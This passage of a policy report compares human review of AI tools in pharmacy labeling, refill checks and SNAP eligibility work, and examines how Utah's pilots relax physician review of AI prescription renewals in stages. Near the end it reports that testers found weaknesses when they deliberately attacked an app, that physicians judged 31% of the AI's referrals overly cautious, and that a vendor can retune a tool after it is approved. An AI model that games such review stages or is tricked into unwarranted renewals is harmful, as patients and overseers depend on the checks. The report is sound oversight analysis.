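| Worst error | Weekly dose labeled daily | Tool and pharmacist both approve the wrong drug | Eligible applicant hears that they don't qualify | Eligible household loses benefits |
| Test before use | No grave errors on 300 labels for weekly medicines (J) | At most 5 wrong approvals on 210 photographs of misfills (J) | Staff's own wording, no answer options, separate pass marks for easy and hard questions (T) | FNS approval (R), then a shadow run that re-reviews flagged and unflagged cases (J) |
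| Automatic checks | Weekly default, and no "daily" without a cancer diagnosis (J) | Barcode scan of the stock bottle (J) | Quotation exists, covers the right state and is in force (J) | Several identity details match, and no notice goes out automatically (J) |
| Who confirms | Pharmacist (R) | Pharmacist, or a trained technician where the state allows it (R) | The merit worker holding the interview (R) | A merit worker (R), and a second one before any closure or cut (J) |
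| What they see first | The prescriber's words, with the draft hidden until they enter the dose and frequency (J) | The vial, the reference picture and plain ticks together (T) | The official rule with its exceptions (J) | The original documents, then the flag (T, indirectly) |
| Monthly sample | Every such label (J) | 100 accepted vials, plus planted photographs (J) | 100 answers that affected a decision (J) | 300 cases from each of four groups (J) |
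| Escalation | Call the prescriber and hold the label (J) | A second person checks every overridden rejection (J) | Ask a policy specialist before the legal deadline (J) | Send to the second merit worker while current benefits continue (J) |
| Stop rule | One draft that turns weekly into daily (J) | 3 wrong approvals in a monthly retest on 50 misfills, or new-looking tablets, for that product only (J) | One invented quotation, or a rule change, for that topic only (J) | One closure based on another person's records (J) |

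### Why the choices differ

The pass marks differ partly because the tools do different jobs. The label tool writes the directions, so any error it makes is a new one. The pill-image tool looks for other people's errors, which are rare. If 15 of 1,000 vials are misfilled, a tool that wrongly approves 5% of misfills will approve fewer than one misfilled vial in 1,000. A pharmacy can also photograph 210 misfills in a few days by putting the wrong tablets in vials, though these need to include plenty of look-alikes. Collecting 300 real prescriptions for weekly medicines takes much longer.

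No chatbot described so far could pass a test as strict as the one for labels. A chatbot can still be useful, because caseworkers working alone get many hard questions wrong. On those questions, it should have to score higher than they do. The required score should be much higher on easy questions, because the Los Angeles experiment implies that a chatbot with less than about 81% accuracy does more harm than good on them.

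What the person sees first depends on what they can compare the output with. There may be nothing on the screen to contradict a wrong methotrexate draft, so the pharmacist reads the prescription before the draft appears. For refills, the pharmacist sees plain ticks from the start, because pharmacists in the trial missed about half as many misfills with them as they did alone, and nobody has published accuracy figures for pharmacists who get the advice later. Caseworkers often don't know the answer to a hard question, so answering first would give them little to compare with the output, and they need to see the rule instead. The order for flags comes from a trial in Colorado, where child-protection teams heard the facts before they looked up the score, although the trial couldn't show whether the order mattered.

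The monthly samples differ because the errors occur at very different rates. An average independent pharmacy fills about three weekly methotrexate prescriptions a month, so it can review them all. If 0.8 misfills per 1,000 vials get past every check, a monthly sample of 100 accepted refills would contain a misfill only about once every 13 months. The pharmacy therefore uses planted photographs to check whether pharmacists are still looking. Wrong policy answers are common enough that a sample of 100 cases should include several.

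The tasks also need different defaults for doubtful cases. The pharmacist holds the label, and the benefits office keeps paying. A policy question comes up while the applicant is waiting, so if the caseworker can't settle it during the interview, it's better to finish the interview, explain that one point is open, and give a date for the answer than to send the applicant home with a "no".

### What a refill check costs

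Suppose 15 of 1,000 refills are misfilled and the image tool correctly judges 98.5% of both good and bad vials. It will then reject about 30 vials, half of them by mistake. Checking a vial takes a pharmacist 30 seconds, a second person's check takes two minutes, and refilling a rejected vial takes ten minutes. Pharmacists override 81% of mistaken rejections, as they did in the trial, and accept any misfill the tool approves.

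The catch rate here is the share of correctly flagged misfills that each person stops. It was about 92% in the trial with the plain display, but it could be lower in a busy pharmacy.

| Per 1,000 refills | 80% catch rate | 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist decides alone | 650 minutes, 3.2 misfills left | 600 minutes, 7.6 left |
| A second person checks every override | 700 minutes, 0.8 left | 680 minutes, 3.9 left |
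| Staff refill every vial the tool rejects | 800 minutes, 0.2 left | 800 minutes, 0.2 left |

When the catch rate falls, the first two options take less time, because each misfill that staff miss saves them ten minutes of refilling. A manager who looked only at staff time would mistake this for greater efficiency.

The third option takes about 160 more minutes of staff time than the second for each extra misfill it prevents if the catch rate is 80%, and about 32 more if it is 50%. If staff time costs $1 a minute and an ordinary misfill costs $100 on average, a second person is the better choice at 80%. At 50%, the pharmacy should allow no pharmacist overrides and refill every rejected vial from a scanned stock bottle. The $100 is only an illustration, and for a blood thinner the third option would be worth it at either catch rate.

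### What a flag check costs

Suppose the tool flags 1,000 SNAP households and 300 of the flags are right. A merit worker takes 10 minutes to read the original evidence in each case. The catch rate is the share of mistaken flags that the worker throws out. For simplicity, assume that no worker throws out a correct flag. A second merit worker independently reviews every case in which the first wants to stop or cut a benefit. The last row uses a stricter cutoff, so the tool flags only 400 of the 1,000 households, and 240 of those flags are right.

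| From the same 1,000 households | 80% catch rate | 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| One merit worker | 10,000 minutes, 140 wrongful losses | 10,000 minutes, 350 |
| Two merit workers | 14,400 minutes, 28 | 16,500 minutes, 175 |
| Two merit workers, stricter cutoff | 6,700 minutes, 6 | 7,200 minutes, 40 |

Two reviews that each catch 50% of mistaken flags leave more wrongful losses than one review that catches 80%, and they take 65% more time. The second worker has more to do because the first passes on so many mistaken flags.

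Suppose the office won't run the tool if it would cause more than 50 wrongful losses in this group. At an 80% catch rate, two workers can meet that limit with the looser cutoff and find all 300 real errors. At 50%, even three workers would leave about 88 wrongful losses. The office would then have to use the stricter cutoff and miss 60 real errors, or give its reviewers more time and see whether their catch rate recovers.

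### When one fact changes

Alendronate, a drug for osteoporosis, is also often taken weekly, but it needs a different check from methotrexate. The 70 mg tablet is for weekly use and the 10 mg tablet for daily use, so software should compare the frequency with the strength rather than ask for a cancer diagnosis. The pharmacist should still look closely, since taking 70 mg every day can injure the esophagus. But this error is less likely to kill than the same error with methotrexate, so a pharmacy could reasonably skip the step of entering the dose before seeing the draft.

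If the refill is for a child, the pill-image tool may miss a dosing error, because the tablets can match a prescription that is itself wrong. For example, if a child weighs 33 pounds (15 kg) but someone recorded the weight as 33 kg, a dose based on that weight would be 2.2 times too high, and the tablets would still match the prescription. The pharmacist has to confirm the child's current weight and recalculate the dose. Many children's medicines are liquids, and two strengths can look identical in a bottle, so the pharmacy would need to rely on the barcode to tell them apart.

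A caseworker should answer an easy policy question before looking at the chatbot. For example, most experienced caseworkers know that a married couple who live together can't apply for SNAP separately, so a wrong suggestion from the chatbot could only do harm. The chatbot should stay closed unless the caseworker asks for it, and if the two answers differ, the caseworker should read the rule.

If a flagged household has no other income, the check should come after payment, because the same $350 benefit may be a third of one family's food money and all of another's. If the household is a new applicant covered by the seven-day deadline, the merit worker should confirm the applicant's identity, decide the case on time and then look into the flag. If the household already gets SNAP, somebody should speak to its members before sending a closure notice, because a lost letter could leave them with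 nothing to eat.

### How Utah relaxes its checks

Published workflows tend to cover only part of the table. For instance, USDA's chart of SNAP automation describes how software in Georgia flags mismatches and a merit worker reviews the case. This process matches one row of the last column. Utah has published more detail about a different kind of tool, AI that renews prescriptions.

Utah's tools are apps that patients use directly, rather than assistants for staff. Once the checks are relaxed, an app can send a renewal to the pharmacy without a physician seeing it first. The tools are worth studying because the state's agreements show how a state can reduce human review in stages.

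The first of these tools comes from the company Doctronic. A patient photographs a prescription label or pill bottle, and the app compares it with pharmacy records and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. But the company had agreed to advance review for the first 250 patients in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state has since tightened the rule. Each medication group now needs its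 own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The change matters because a mixed batch may contain very few requests for the riskiest drugs. Suppose 4% of requests are for blood thinners and the AI gets one in ten of those wrong. A mixed batch of 250 requests would include about 10 for blood thinners, with a 35% chance that the AI got all of them right. A batch of 250 blood thinner requests would contain about 25 errors.

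Groups can still be too broad. Doctronic's original drug list put flecainide, a risky medicine for irregular heartbeat, in the same class as common drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure. If the state used those classes as its groups, 250 heart prescriptions might have included no flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, which never included methotrexate.

Four other companies have similar agreements. Legion renews psychiatric medicines, August AI refills medicines for long-term conditions, Nolla prescribes acne creams and gels, and Expect Fitness plans pelvic floor exercises. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists the stages for Nolla and reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight.

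| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later sample | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group (at first, 250 patients in total) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No number in the signed agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
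| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | – |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's second stage as a review of a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that stage.

### What counts as passing

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's tool to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A tool that passed with exactly four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. That result is good enough to move to a second stage in which physicians still read everything, but is weak evidence for dropping review altogether.

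Doctronic would have failed Legion's test. In its first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two supported renewal. But because only the disagreements got a second review, that review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 91% too.

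Raw agreement is a poor pass mark. According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, another physician might also have failed a test that required 98% agreement. A third person should settle each disagreement, as in a blind re-review, and the office should count only the cases in which the tool was wrong.

Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That may well help patients, but it would also make the earlier results out of date, since the tool would start approving cases it used to refer to physicians. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, has warned about this kind of change after a tool is approved, according to TechTarget's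 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A tuned tool should go back to the first stage, at least for the kinds of case it now handles differently.

Patients may also try to trick Utah's tools into renewing a prescription they shouldn't, a risk that tools used by staff mostly avoid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the app. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but a clinician still had to approve every request at that point, so this is little evidence of how the app would perform without that approval.

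### Which of the four tasks can relax

Reviewing decisions afterwards works only if the reviewer can catch errors before they cause harm. A weekly review may be fine for acne cream, where the most likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. For methotrexate it would be too late, so the pharmacist should keep checking every label before it prints, however many good drafts the tool has produced.

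Ordinary refills are a better candidate for fewer second checks. A pharmacy could start by having a second person check every vial. After a few hundred vials without a serious error, it could limit the second check to vials where the pharmacist overrides a rejection. Look-alike tablets should have their own batch. The final check that state law requires stays in place.

Policy answers should be batched by topic. A specialist might read the first 250 answers about student eligibility before caseworkers act on them, then a monthly sample. When Congress or the state changes the student rules, the specialist would start again with the next 250 answers on that topic, while checks on other topics continue as before. Rare topics would take a long time to reach monthly sampling, and some might never reach it.

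A merit worker must decide every SNAP flag unless the law changes or a federal demonstration project allows otherwise. The office could drop the second worker for flags that only lead to a request for a missing pay stub, as long as a missed reply deadline doesn't close the case automatically. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud, and this tool couldn't distinguish a household that never got the letter from one that ignored it.
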